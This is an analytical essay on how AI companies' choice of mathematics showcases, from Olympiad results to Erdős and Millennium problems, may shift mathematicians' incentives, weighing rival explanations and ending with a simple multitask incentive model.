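# How AI labs' choice of demonstration tasks affects the incentives of academic fields, with mathematics as the main case

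## The question, and what would count as an answer

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies demonstrate their models on tasks from academic disciplines outside their own, and in 2025 and 2026 they used mathematics most prominently. In July 2025, several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* treats this result as the tipping point. By spring 2026, the companies were announcing answers to questions that professional mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades.

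Mathematicians build careers on answering such questions, so a company that picks one as a showpiece may affect the field's incentives, meaning the credit, posts, grants, students and standing that its members gain or lose through their choice of work. Whether it does is a narrower question than whether AI is changing mathematics. AI could transform the subject even if the choice of showpieces made no difference, and then asking companies to choose differently would achieve nothing.

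The dispute became public in 2026. In June, a working group of mathematicians and other scholars issued the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, signed a sharper statement, which Tao (2026) posted under the title *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. By October, Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* was describing a summer of turmoil.

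### Tasks, problems and proofs

A demonstration task is one that a developer picks and publicises to show what its model can do. For example, on 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about points in the plane. The model was internal, meaning that OpenAI used it but had not released it to outsiders.

The conjecture concerned an open problem about how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly distance 1 apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Paul Erdős, the Hungarian mathematician who posed the question in 1946, found a rescaled grid that gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. Because log log n grows without limit, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. OpenAI's model disproved this by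 constructing arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The true rate of growth remained unknown, since the best upper bound at the time was of order n^(4/3).

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) gives a participant's account of building one. About 35 mathematicians each brought one or two research-level problems whose answers a computer could check. ChatGPT solved many of them within 15 minutes, so the group had to write harder ones until it had 50. Mathematicians, rather than developers, also chose the ten questions in First Proof, a challenge of February 2026. A list made for another purpose can become a benchmark too. Thomas Bloom, now at the University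 of Manchester, began cataloguing Erdős's problems on a website in 2023 for his own use. The Stanford mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman explained in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* that the AI labs later realised the site could serve as a benchmark.

A proof is an argument that shows a statement must be true, given assumptions that mathematicians already accept. A short example is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, the result leaves remainder 1 when divided by any prime on the list. Its prime factors must therefore be missing from the list, so no finite list of primes is complete.

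Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check a proof, and formalization means rewriting a proof in such a language. The check covers correctness only. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, a theorem nobody would find interesting. The gap between checking a proof and understanding it became very wide in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the primes, as more than seventeen million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, reports that outsiders certified the proof within a day, before anyone had written out the argument for human readers.

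### What mathematicians work for

The geometer William Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), described a profession driven by "theorem-credits". Credit goes chiefly to whoever proves a result first. The American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines (2005) note that a mathematician's career may depend on recognition of the work, and warn against premature claims because they injure the community "by restraining those working toward the same goal". This warning implies that an announcement by itself can lead people to stop working on a problem.

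Mathematicians turn credit into a career mainly by publishing papers. *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics*, a 2009 statement by the American Mathematical Society, describes the publication record as the basic "statistic" behind promotion, salary and funding. That record is usually short. Of 40 young mathematicians who won Sloan Fellowships in 2005–2006, 70% had averaged two or fewer articles a year over the previous five years, according to the society's 2015 statement on publication rates. Losing one problem can therefore remove a large part of a young researcher's case for a job.

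Other mathematicians judge that case. According to the society's statement on evaluation letters, universities often ask for letters from specialists who have neither supervised the candidate nor written papers with them. A candidate's prospects therefore depend on what senior people in the subfield consider difficult and worth doing, and a public demonstration could plausibly change their opinion.

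Doctoral students in mathematics depend less on grants than an outsider might expect. According to the society's statement on graduate programs, US federal agencies fund a smaller share of active researchers in mathematics than in the physical or biological sciences, and departments typically support students as teaching assistants. A funder could therefore change its priorities after a demonstration without affecting most doctoral students' pay.

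The same statement says that students start thesis research after two or three years of courses. *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2005) says that the adviser then supplies problems, often ones that "he or she would otherwise solve and publish". A stock of good unsolved problems is therefore part of what an adviser offers students, and a solver that uses up that stock deprives future students of possible thesis problems.

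Mathematicians also share unfinished ideas. In January 2009 Timothy Gowers proposed posting a problem online and letting anyone with something to say contribute, an experiment he named the Polymath Project (recounted in Quanta Magazine). This openness depends on people trusting that they will get credit. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who joined the project, warned in September 2026 that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a large AI effort to solve it first. He wrote that incentives may now favour keeping promising directions private (quoted in Willison 2026). Tao is well placed to make this forecast, but confirming it would require a record of what people shared before and after such AI efforts began.

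This system had critics long before the present dispute. Thurston thought the emphasis on theorem-credits held mathematics back because it undervalued explanation and the work of the wider group. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, answered that his conclusions were compatible with their own if he confined them to education. The mathematician David Bessis raised a similar worry in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), asking what incentive anyone has to make sense of an AI result once somebody has announced it in a casual post. A complaint that mathematics rewards solving over understanding is therefore poor evidence by itself that AI companies caused the imbalance.

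Mathematicians valued famous problems because solving one usually required understanding something new. A problem that has resisted every known method for decades tends to need a new one, which then works on other problems too. The Fields medallists called such problems "landmarks and lighthouses". A solution served as a proxy for understanding, which is hard to measure directly. The unit distance result was still partly such a proxy. Bloom gave "a moderated yes" when he asked himself whether people now understood discrete geometry better, and he and three colleagues soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. Readers learned nothing comparable from the Riemann proof on the day it was certified.

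### The chain under test

The claim that demonstrations alter a field's incentives has four links:

1. A lab chooses a task from the field.
2. It publicises the result.
3. People in the field, or those who fund it, revise what they expect or reward.
4. Behaviour changes: people pick different problems, share less, move to other employers or stay away from the subject.

The companies' own announcements document the first two links, and some changes in behaviour are also easy to find. The third link is harder to document because it consists of opinions and decisions that few people write down. Without evidence of it, the fourth may have some other cause. For example, Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine. The reason he gives is that AI can solve the problems,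 so he might have stopped even if the solutions had appeared quietly in journals.

### Three rival explanations

Alon's remark suggests the first rival explanation, which is capability itself. A sufficiently strong solver can drive people out of a subject without any company or publicity campaign. Thurston described doing this early in his career, when he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to avoid the area, and graduate students stopped studying it, although he thought many approachable questions remained. He blamed papers that were too hard for newcomers to learn from and the shortage of credit left for anyone else.

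Thurston's later work on three-dimensional spaces complicates the case for capability. He concentrated on explaining his methods, sent notes to about 1,200 people and chose not to publish some theorems he could prove, and the subject flourished. This is one man's recollection of two different topics, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that the same solver can have opposite effects on a field depending on how it shares its results.

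Wide access to the tools is the second rival explanation. Bloom was surprised that, before the unit distance announcement, most new AI results on his list came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models. In January 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, both in their early twenties, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and Price says he cannot verify such solutions himself. Access can also explain changes in teaching without any demonstration on a famous problem. Joel David Hamkins of the University of Notre Dame told Quanta Magazine that he can no longer assign the homework he used to, because AI writes a substantial fraction of what students hand in.

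The third rival explanation is pressure on budgets and jobs that was already there. The Leiden working group wrote of "underfunding of higher education and precarious academic employment", and argued that tight university budgets push researchers into collaborations with technology companies on unequal terms. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* contains no figures on either point, so it identifies a possible cause but doesn't show how large it is. Moves to industry are especially hard to attribute to one cause. Alon says first-rate mathematicians have joined AI companies because the pay is good and because "maybe this is where the action now is". Good pay is consistent with budget pressure, but the other reason is consistent with both capability and publicity.

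### One thesis problem, four explanations

An invented case shows how the explanations differ. Clara is in the fourth year of a doctorate in graph theory, the study of networks, working on a problem her adviser gave her. An AI lab announces that its internal model has solved the problem. Within a year, she leaves graph theory for another branch of mathematics.

The useful evidence is what other students do after an AI solves one student's problem, especially students whose own problems are still open. Her loss alone doesn't show an effect specific to AI, because a human rival could also have solved the problem first.

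| Explanation | Why Clara changes course | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's choice and publicity | Her adviser and likely employers now think of graph theory as work for machines | Students leave graph theory after the announcement, but stay in subjects that models handle equally well and no lab has featured |
| Capability | A model could solve her next problem too, whoever announced it | Students leave every subject within the models' reach, and leave just as fast where the results came out in ordinary papers |
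| Access to the tools | Any competitor with a subscription could reach her next problem first | Departures begin when a strong model goes on public sale; news of an internal model changes little |
| Budget and job pressure | Her university had already cut the posts she hoped for | Departures begin before the announcement and follow the cuts, even in subjects that models handle badly |

In real cases, the causes will be harder to separate. A department short of money may react more strongly to an announcement, and an announcement may lead people to try the tools. It is therefore sensible to estimate how much each cause contributes.

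The hardest part will be separating the effects of publicity from those of capability, because labs naturally show off what their models do well. Most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas. If graph theorists change direction after a graph-theory demonstration, either the publicity or the models' capability could explain it. A different comparison is possible when a lab announces a result from an internal model. Until the model is released, outsiders know what it can do but cannot use it, so access to it cannot explain any changes in that period.

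Bloom's list offers another way to study the effect of a lab's selection, because chance played some part in which problems the labs attempted. In one 2026 project, a Google DeepMind team tried only the 353 open problems that somebody had already written in formal logic. Volunteers may have formalized the simpler statements first, so the split is not random. Even so, comparing how much human work continued on those 353 problems and on the rest would be better evidence of that effect than counting departures from mathematics as a whole.

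## How labs choose and present their demonstration tasks

Google DeepMind's 353 Erdős problems stood out because a computer could check the answers. Checkability is one of four reasons behind the labs' choice of tasks, along with difficulty, fame and a belief that skill in mathematics carries over to other kinds of reasoning. The labs' own documents are good evidence of what they tried and when they announced it, but weaker evidence of motive, since companies write them partly to impress customers.

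### Answers that a computer can check

OpenAI called mathematics "a particularly clear testbed for reasoning" when it announced the unit distance result in May 2026. The company wrote that the problems are precise and that others can check a proposed proof. Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad model, had said in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that people agree more easily about a proof than about a poem. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in his Nobel lecture of December 2024 that he looks for scientific problems with a huge space of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. Mathematics has an unusually clear measure of success.

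An automatic check also gives a developer something to train on. OpenAI described an early version of the loop in 2022, using Lean and problems from textbooks and school competitions:

1. Researchers give the model a collection of formal statements of varying difficulty.
2. The model writes candidate proofs, and Lean accepts or rejects them.
3. Researchers add the accepted proofs to the training data and train the model again.
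4. The improved model proves some statements that it could not prove before, and those proofs go into the next round.

No person has to grade the proofs, so the loop can run as long as researchers have suitable statements. Nobody has to know the answer beforehand, so an open problem could in principle work as well as a textbook exercise. But in its accounts of the 2026 results, OpenAI presents open problems as tests of its models and does not mention training on them.

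Google DeepMind maintains *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of open problems written in Lean. Contributors can take problems from textbooks, research papers, online forums and lists such as Bloom's. The main danger is a bad translation, because a model can then prove a statement that differs from the original problem and still pass Lean's check. The maintainers rely on human reviewers to catch these errors, and plan to use AlphaProof, DeepMind's proving system, to look for more.

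Labs sometimes choose tasks that are hard to check. Wei's colleague Sheryl Hsu told Scientific American that earlier models were already good at problems with a single numerical answer. Written proofs appealed to the team partly because they are harder to grade, like most real work. In 2025, OpenAI had three former Olympiad medallists grade the proofs instead of using software. The First Proof questions in February 2026 were also difficult to grade, and OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such questions "is hard to establish without expert review". By August, the model was writing Lean versions of its own proofs, which removed much of the need for expert graders.

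### Difficulty that still separates models

A test on which every model gets full marks cannot show which model is best. Wei described how quickly OpenAI had needed harder tests. Only a year and a half before the interview, his colleagues were often thinking about fifth-grade homework, which takes a person who is good at mathematics a second or two per question. They moved on to an American school contest that allows around ten minutes per problem, and then to the Olympiad, which allows 90 minutes. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, calls this scale of thinking time "AGI time", after artificial general intelligence, and says that the next target is problems needing weeks or months of thought.

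Epoch AI, a research organisation, built the FrontierMath benchmark from hundreds of original problems by expert mathematicians. It was meant to stay difficult for longer than earlier benchmarks. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days.

OpenAI paid for the work, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know it. Fortune (2025) reported that an Epoch contractor complained publicly and that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, then apologised. He said that Epoch's contract with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure. He also acknowledged that OpenAI could see a large fraction of the problems and solutions, though not a set that Epoch held back for independent testing, and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material it could see. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of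 the AI industry, called the public presentation of o3, the OpenAI model involved, "manipulative and disgraceful". The episode doesn't show that OpenAI misused its access, but it does show that some mathematicians contributed to a company's showcase without knowing who was paying for it, which might have changed their decision to take part.

FrontierMath remained difficult for AI models for less than two years after that. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. OpenAI rounds the score to 98% in *Accelerating scientific discovery*, a page addressed to researchers. The 5% and 97.6% scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems in June 2026, but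 no plausible correction would account for a rise of that size.

Once a benchmark saturates, a developer can commission harder questions or turn to problems that mathematicians have failed to solve. Open problems don't have to be written, and they are already known to be hard. Labs looking for harder tasks therefore moved away from questions written for machines and towards questions that people were working on. This matters to the field because a developer can give the same exam to each new model, but an open problem stops being open for mathematicians as well as models once it is first solved.

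Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) has since combined the two approaches in a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Bloom selected the problems, and every system must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. This fixes the denominator of the success rate in advance, although each success still reduces the stock of open problems.

### Fame that outsiders recognise

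The labs emphasize a problem's fame more when they present results than in any rule they have published. In the unit distance announcement, OpenAI quoted a 2005 book that calls the problem "possibly the best known" in its area, and added that Erdős had offered money for a solution. The company also said that the model solved the problem during a run on a collection of Erdős problems, and that it had not aimed the model at this one in particular. Fame therefore probably influenced what OpenAI announced in May more than what it tried.

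By September, OpenAI was also choosing problems for their fame. It set its agents to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, and later cited its success on one of them in a message to customers about using AI agents at work. Those customers could recognise a famous problem even though few of them could follow the proof.

In *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI has tried to grade open problems by how many mathematicians would care about the answer. A "solid result" would please a strong researcher in the area but attract little notice elsewhere, while the median mathematician would want to hear about a "breakthrough". A lab seeking attention has good reason to aim for the top of the scale, which is also where the results that make mathematicians' careers are found.

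Practical use seems to have had little influence on the choice of tasks. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results OpenAI released on 6 October. These included a slightly faster way to compute the Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing. He expected applications to follow if people came to understand the ideas behind the results.

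A famous target can also affect people who were working on a related but less famous problem. Anthropic explained in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (10 August 2026) that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked its model Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the important points where a function called the zeta function equals zero lie on a single vertical line. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself while he sent messages such as "keep going".

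Claude did not prove the Riemann hypothesis on that occasion, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Number theorists had been raising that minimum gradually for years, and Claude's advance built on their papers and overtook their next result on this less famous question. Scientific American observed that most serious mathematicians would never attempt the hypothesis itself because they would regard it as a waste of time, and on that account Sumner's choice of it as a target took away nobody's thesis problem.

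### The belief that mathematics carries over

OpenAI's researchers say they are interested in mathematics partly because the work could help in other fields. Wei told Scientific American that his team used general methods "in the hope that they'll also apply to domains beyond math". According to The Decoder, Bubeck argues that because one mistake can ruin a long proof, a system that finishes one must be able to find and repair its own errors, an ability that would also be useful in biology or materials science. He compares this to teaching mathematics to students who will never write a proof in their working lives. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University similarly told Quanta Magazine that companies see combining the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics as the key to general intelligence.

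In a post on X, Marcus wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that success on highly verifiable mathematical problems generalises to everything else. He added that outsiders did not know how many tests a company had run or how many had failed. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, a post in his newsletter, raised the possibility that the May experiment was meant more to market a new model than to advance computer-aided mathematics.

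He is right that the announcements don't show that mathematical training helps with other tasks, but his first complaint is too sweeping if it means that such training never does. To show that it helps, a developer would have to take two models that differ only in their mathematical training and test both on something else, such as planning a laboratory experiment. OpenAI's announcements of May, August, September and October 2026 contain no such comparison. Hsu said in 2025 that she and her colleagues were applying the Olympiad methods beyond mathematics, but her statement doesn't establish how well this worked.

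A lab can act on the belief even if it is false. Mathematics would still provide good publicity, but the lab would have less reason to prefer it to another subject with checkable answers.

### From the Olympiad to the ten results of August

The Olympiad was an unusually clean demonstration in one respect, because the contest organisers chose the problems. OpenAI announced its score of 35 points out of 42 on 19 July 2025, and Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Only 26 of the 630 human contestants did better. The two companies then disagreed publicly about the timing. Hassabis wrote on X that his company had waited at the request of the Olympiad's board, so that the students could be recognised first. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that his team had waited for the closing ceremony, as an organiser had asked. OpenAI's failure on one of the six problems was public, but The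 Decoder reported complaints that the company had not disclosed the model's architecture, training data or costs.

Open problems made it harder to judge a claim of success. Bubeck posted that OpenAI's models had found solutions to ten Erdős problems listed as open. The models had mainly found existing solutions in the literature, but many readers thought he meant new proofs, and Hassabis criticised him publicly. The confusion arose because "open" on a list may only mean that the list's maintainer does not know of a solution. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's models have since produced more than ten original solutions.

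A similar problem caused more anger in August 2026. On August 1, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. The results included better limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, the first proof that non-sofic groups exist, and solutions to three Erdős problems. In the first version of its announcement, OpenAI said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

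Mathematicians who read the nearly 250 pages of proofs disagreed about two of the most exciting results. In *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Howlett), Steven Miller of Yeshiva University accuses OpenAI of in effect plagiarising his research. The sphere-packing proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016, which OpenAI's paper presented as its own. In *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* (3 August 2026), Miller said that he was impressed by the achievement but could not find a contact address for the work and had received no useful reply.

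Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge made a milder criticism of the non-sofic groups result. Its key step combined ideas from 2016 and 2019 papers, so OpenAI's announcement was wrong to claim a decade without progress on the question. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit those ideas in the paper, and he blamed "the big PR machine" for that sentence in the announcement. OpenAI later removed the claim.

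Miller has a personal stake in the charge of misconduct, and Fournier-Facio's account suggests carelessness in at least one of the two cases. The deleted sentence matters more for the field's incentives than who is to blame. Mathematicians who help decide on a job or a grant outside their speciality are more likely to read a company's announcement than 250 pages of proofs. If they read there that nobody had made progress for ten years, the people who did make progress lose credit they had earned.

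OpenAI also did not say how many problems it had tried, as Willison pointed out on the day of the release. A mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) later passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, which would be a success rate of 2%. Nobody has confirmed the number, but it shows how much counting failures can affect the success rate and the cost. OpenAI said that the tokens, the units of text that a model produces and customers pay for, would have cost about $2,000 for all ten solutions, or $200 each. If the rumour is correct and each failure cost as much as a success, the total would have been nearer $100,000.

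OpenAI then used the results to market GPT-6 Astra. At the launch, it promoted the model's advances on long-standing problems, and the subjects listed in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) match those of the August release almost exactly.

### Navier–Stokes and the effect of a rumour

OpenAI's account of its next showcase shows that a lab may also choose a problem because a rival could be close to solving it. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its staff heard rumours on 1 September 2026 that somebody had resolved two Millennium problems. They also had a new internal model with much better results than the last, and decided to try it on all the Millennium problems still open, a few other high-impact problems and some they considered easier.

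One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. Nearly 100 agents, copies of the model working together, solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI took this as a sign that the Navier–Stokes problem, a similar problem about fluids with viscosity, was the most promising target. It moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started, roughly 10,000 agents produced a proof that a fluid with a smooth start and a smooth force acting on it can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

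The company was therefore selecting problems during the experiment. Calling the outcome one success in six Millennium problems would be misleading, because the company took agents off the other five before giving them a comparable effort. Willison estimated that the 300 billion tokens used across all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had solved a different version of the Euler problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI announced its own proof on 8 September, 12 hours after they announced theirs. OpenAI acknowledged that they had solved that version first, and said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen their work before they released it. It could not rule out that anonymised data from their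 use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) presented the affair as a test of whether researchers can safely use a lab's tools on unpublished discoveries.

Tao warned that same month that a rumour could set off a large AI effort. OpenAI's account describes such a case, with dates and token counts. It is strong evidence of how one lab behaved in one week, and it gives mathematicians an obvious reason to be more guarded, but it doesn't show whether they actually share less.

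### The release of 6 October

A month later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers, sorted into 372 groups, one for each problem, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence about how to share them. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most came from a single prompt to a single agent, unlike the Navier–Stokes solution, which came from a swarm. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

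This time there was an attempt count. OpenAI said that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, a figure that The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) also carried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, broke the successes down. OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. These percentages all use 372 as the denominator, so they describe the quality of the published results. To find out how often the model succeeded, you have to divide by 4,000:

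| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 tried |
|---|---|---|
| Any listed result, full or partial | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which hardly changes the totals.

Leech and colleagues compare the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. They don't say how many problems the earlier figure covered or who picked them, and without that the comparison means little. Suppose a lab first solves 45 of 100 problems that specialists consider promising, and then solves 372 of 4,000 from across mathematics. Its success rate has fallen from 45% to 9%, although it has solved eight times as many problems and may be using a better model. The October figure has a stated denominator, but outsiders still can't tell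 from it how OpenAI assembled the 4,000 problems. A list weighted towards precisely stated questions would favour the model.

The solved problems include 90 from a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. OpenAI's success rate on that list was 18% if it tried all 500, and higher if it tried fewer. Even 18% is about double the overall rate, which is puzzling because one would expect important problems to be harder. Perhaps the AI ranking is a poor guide to difficulty, or perhaps the important problems received more effort.

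OpenAI did give at least one of them special treatment. The most striking result in number theory was the first proof that the zeta function has no zeros in a band near each edge of the strip where mathematicians look for them. Leech and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, this proof did not come from the standard procedure, so the average of three hours does not indicate how much work it took. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded it the following month. Another headline result showed that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known the corresponding fact about whole numbers since 1970.

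A doctoral student who hears only about the 372 successes may think that a model will soon solve her own problem too. Reporting the number of attempts corrects that impression, since more than 90% of the problems yielded no listed result. But 9% is not the probability that a model will solve her problem, because the 4,000 were not a random sample, and a more determined attempt or a later model might succeed where this one failed. A list of the failures would help her more than the percentage. Researchers could also use it to check whether people leave problems more quickly when a model has solved them than when it has tried and failed.

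In late October, labs returned to presenting proofs of single famous theorems. On the 26th, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November, three months after Sumner's first attempt.

### Why OpenAI keeps testing on mathematics

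Some mathematicians asked OpenAI to stop, and its October announcement explained why it continued. The company said it wanted to give scientists access to its best capabilities and was working towards a responsible release of the model behind the results. It said it therefore had to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics and other sciences, so that it could develop tools for those fields faster. In September, it had given another reason, writing that it was important "to inform the world about the pace of AI progress".

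The first reason justifies testing, but it doesn't by itself justify announcing the results or using problems that people are working on, because a company can learn what its model does well from its own unpublished questions. The second reason justifies publicity, because a famous problem conveys the pace of progress to the public far better than a benchmark score does. This second reason also gives OpenAI an incentive to keep choosing the problems that mathematicians value most.

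Marcus's objection about undisclosed methods is weaker than it was in May. For the October release, OpenAI published the number of problems attempted, estimates of the computing used and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Leech and colleagues still object that only the ten results with summaries came with the prompts that produced them. The model was also still internal, so nobody outside the company could repeat the test or try the model on their own list of problems.

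Labs also choose demonstration tasks from subjects other than mathematics. A few days before OpenAI's August release, Anthropic announced that Claude had found weaknesses in cryptographic systems, work that took $100,000 in tokens, according to Willison. Cryptography resembles mathematics in that others can check whether an attack works.

OpenAI presents its work in biology differently from its work in mathematics. In *Accelerating scientific discovery*, it promotes GPT-6 Astra by citing a FrontierMath score and open problems the model has helped to solve. It promotes GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, by describing work the model can assist with, such as reasoning about evidence in genomics and drug discovery. One likely reason is that a biological hypothesis needs an experiment before anyone can call it a success. Researchers in the field do that experiment and get credit for it. When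 a model finishes a proof, mathematicians are left to explain it and find uses for it. Their profession has never rewarded that work as well as proving theorems, as Thurston complained in 1994.

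## What formal models predict

In a profession that already rewards proofs more than explanations, the publicity from an AI showcase could make solving problems look even more valuable, or it could make human solutions look less special and leave more credit for explaining. Formal models can show which assumptions lead to each outcome, but not how large the effect is.

Two models cover different parts of the causal chain. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, take a change in rewards as given and work out how a person reallocates effort among several tasks. Their model covers the step from the third link, revised rewards, to the fourth, changed behaviour. Pal and Park (2026), in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*, model job applicants together with the recruiters who judge them, so their game covers both links. Neither model includes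 an AI lab, so anyone studying the first two links, the choice of a task and the publicity, has to add them.

### Rewards for several tasks at once

Holmstrom and Milgrom begin with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that tests measure and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

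In the model, an employer benefits from several kinds of effort but can measure some only imperfectly and others not at all. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each measured unit. The employee puts more effort into each task until the extra pay no longer outweighs the extra burden. If work on one task makes work on another more burdensome, the tasks are substitutes, and a higher rate for the first draws effort away from the second. If it makes the other task easier, they are complements, and a higher rate for one increases effort on both.

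An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by paying less for competing tasks. Only the second method works for a task that nobody can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house, where attention to detail is essential but harder to measure than finishing on time. They prove that, under their assumptions, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus for finishing on time. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to science, where researchers may work on getting papers accepted and put too little effort into difficult verification.

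### Solving and explaining: an illustration

Imagine a mathematician who divides her effort between solving problems, a1, and explaining results to other people, a2. She gets w1 for each unit of solving and w2 for each unit of explaining. The formulas and numbers here are an illustration chosen for simplicity, and nobody has estimated them from data:

- Reward: w1·a1 + w2·a2
- Cost: ½a1² + ½a2² + k·a1·a2

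The squared terms make each extra unit of effort harder than the last, and k measures how much one task gets in the way of the other. She does best when the reward for one more unit of each task equals its cost:

- w1 = a1 + k·a2
- w2 = a2 + k·a1

The first equation gives a1 = w1 − k·a2. Substituting this into the second gives w2 = a2 + k·w1 − k²·a2, which rearranges to

a2 = (w2 − k·w1) / (1 − k²).

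By the same steps, a1 = (w1 − k·w2) / (1 − k²). With k = 0.5 and w2 = 1, the results are:

| Reward for solving (w1) | Effort on solving (a1) | Effort on explaining (a2) | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |

A showcase that raised the reward for solving problems from 1 to 1.5 would halve a researcher's effort on explaining. If it lowered the reward to 0.5, her effort on explaining would rise by half. The same announcement could therefore increase or decrease that effort, depending on whether it lowers or raises the reward a human gets for solving a problem.

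If the reward for solving problems falls to 0.5, she stops solving them altogether and her total effort falls by a quarter. Cutting it further would not make her explain more. If both rewards rose to 1.5 instead, she would do one unit of solving and one of explaining. Drug companies seem to balance rewards in a similar way. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (1999) found in *Balancing Incentives* that firms with strong promotion incentives for basic research also gave strong incentives for applied research.

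Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best reward for the measured task. If w2 is only the satisfaction she gets from explaining, and others can measure her solutions perfectly, the best w1 is B1 − k·B2, where B1 and B2 are the values to everyone else of one more unit of solving and of explaining. If B1 is 1.5, B2 is 1 and k is 0.5, the best w1 is 1. Rewarding solving at its full value of 1.5 would draw too much effort away from explaining.

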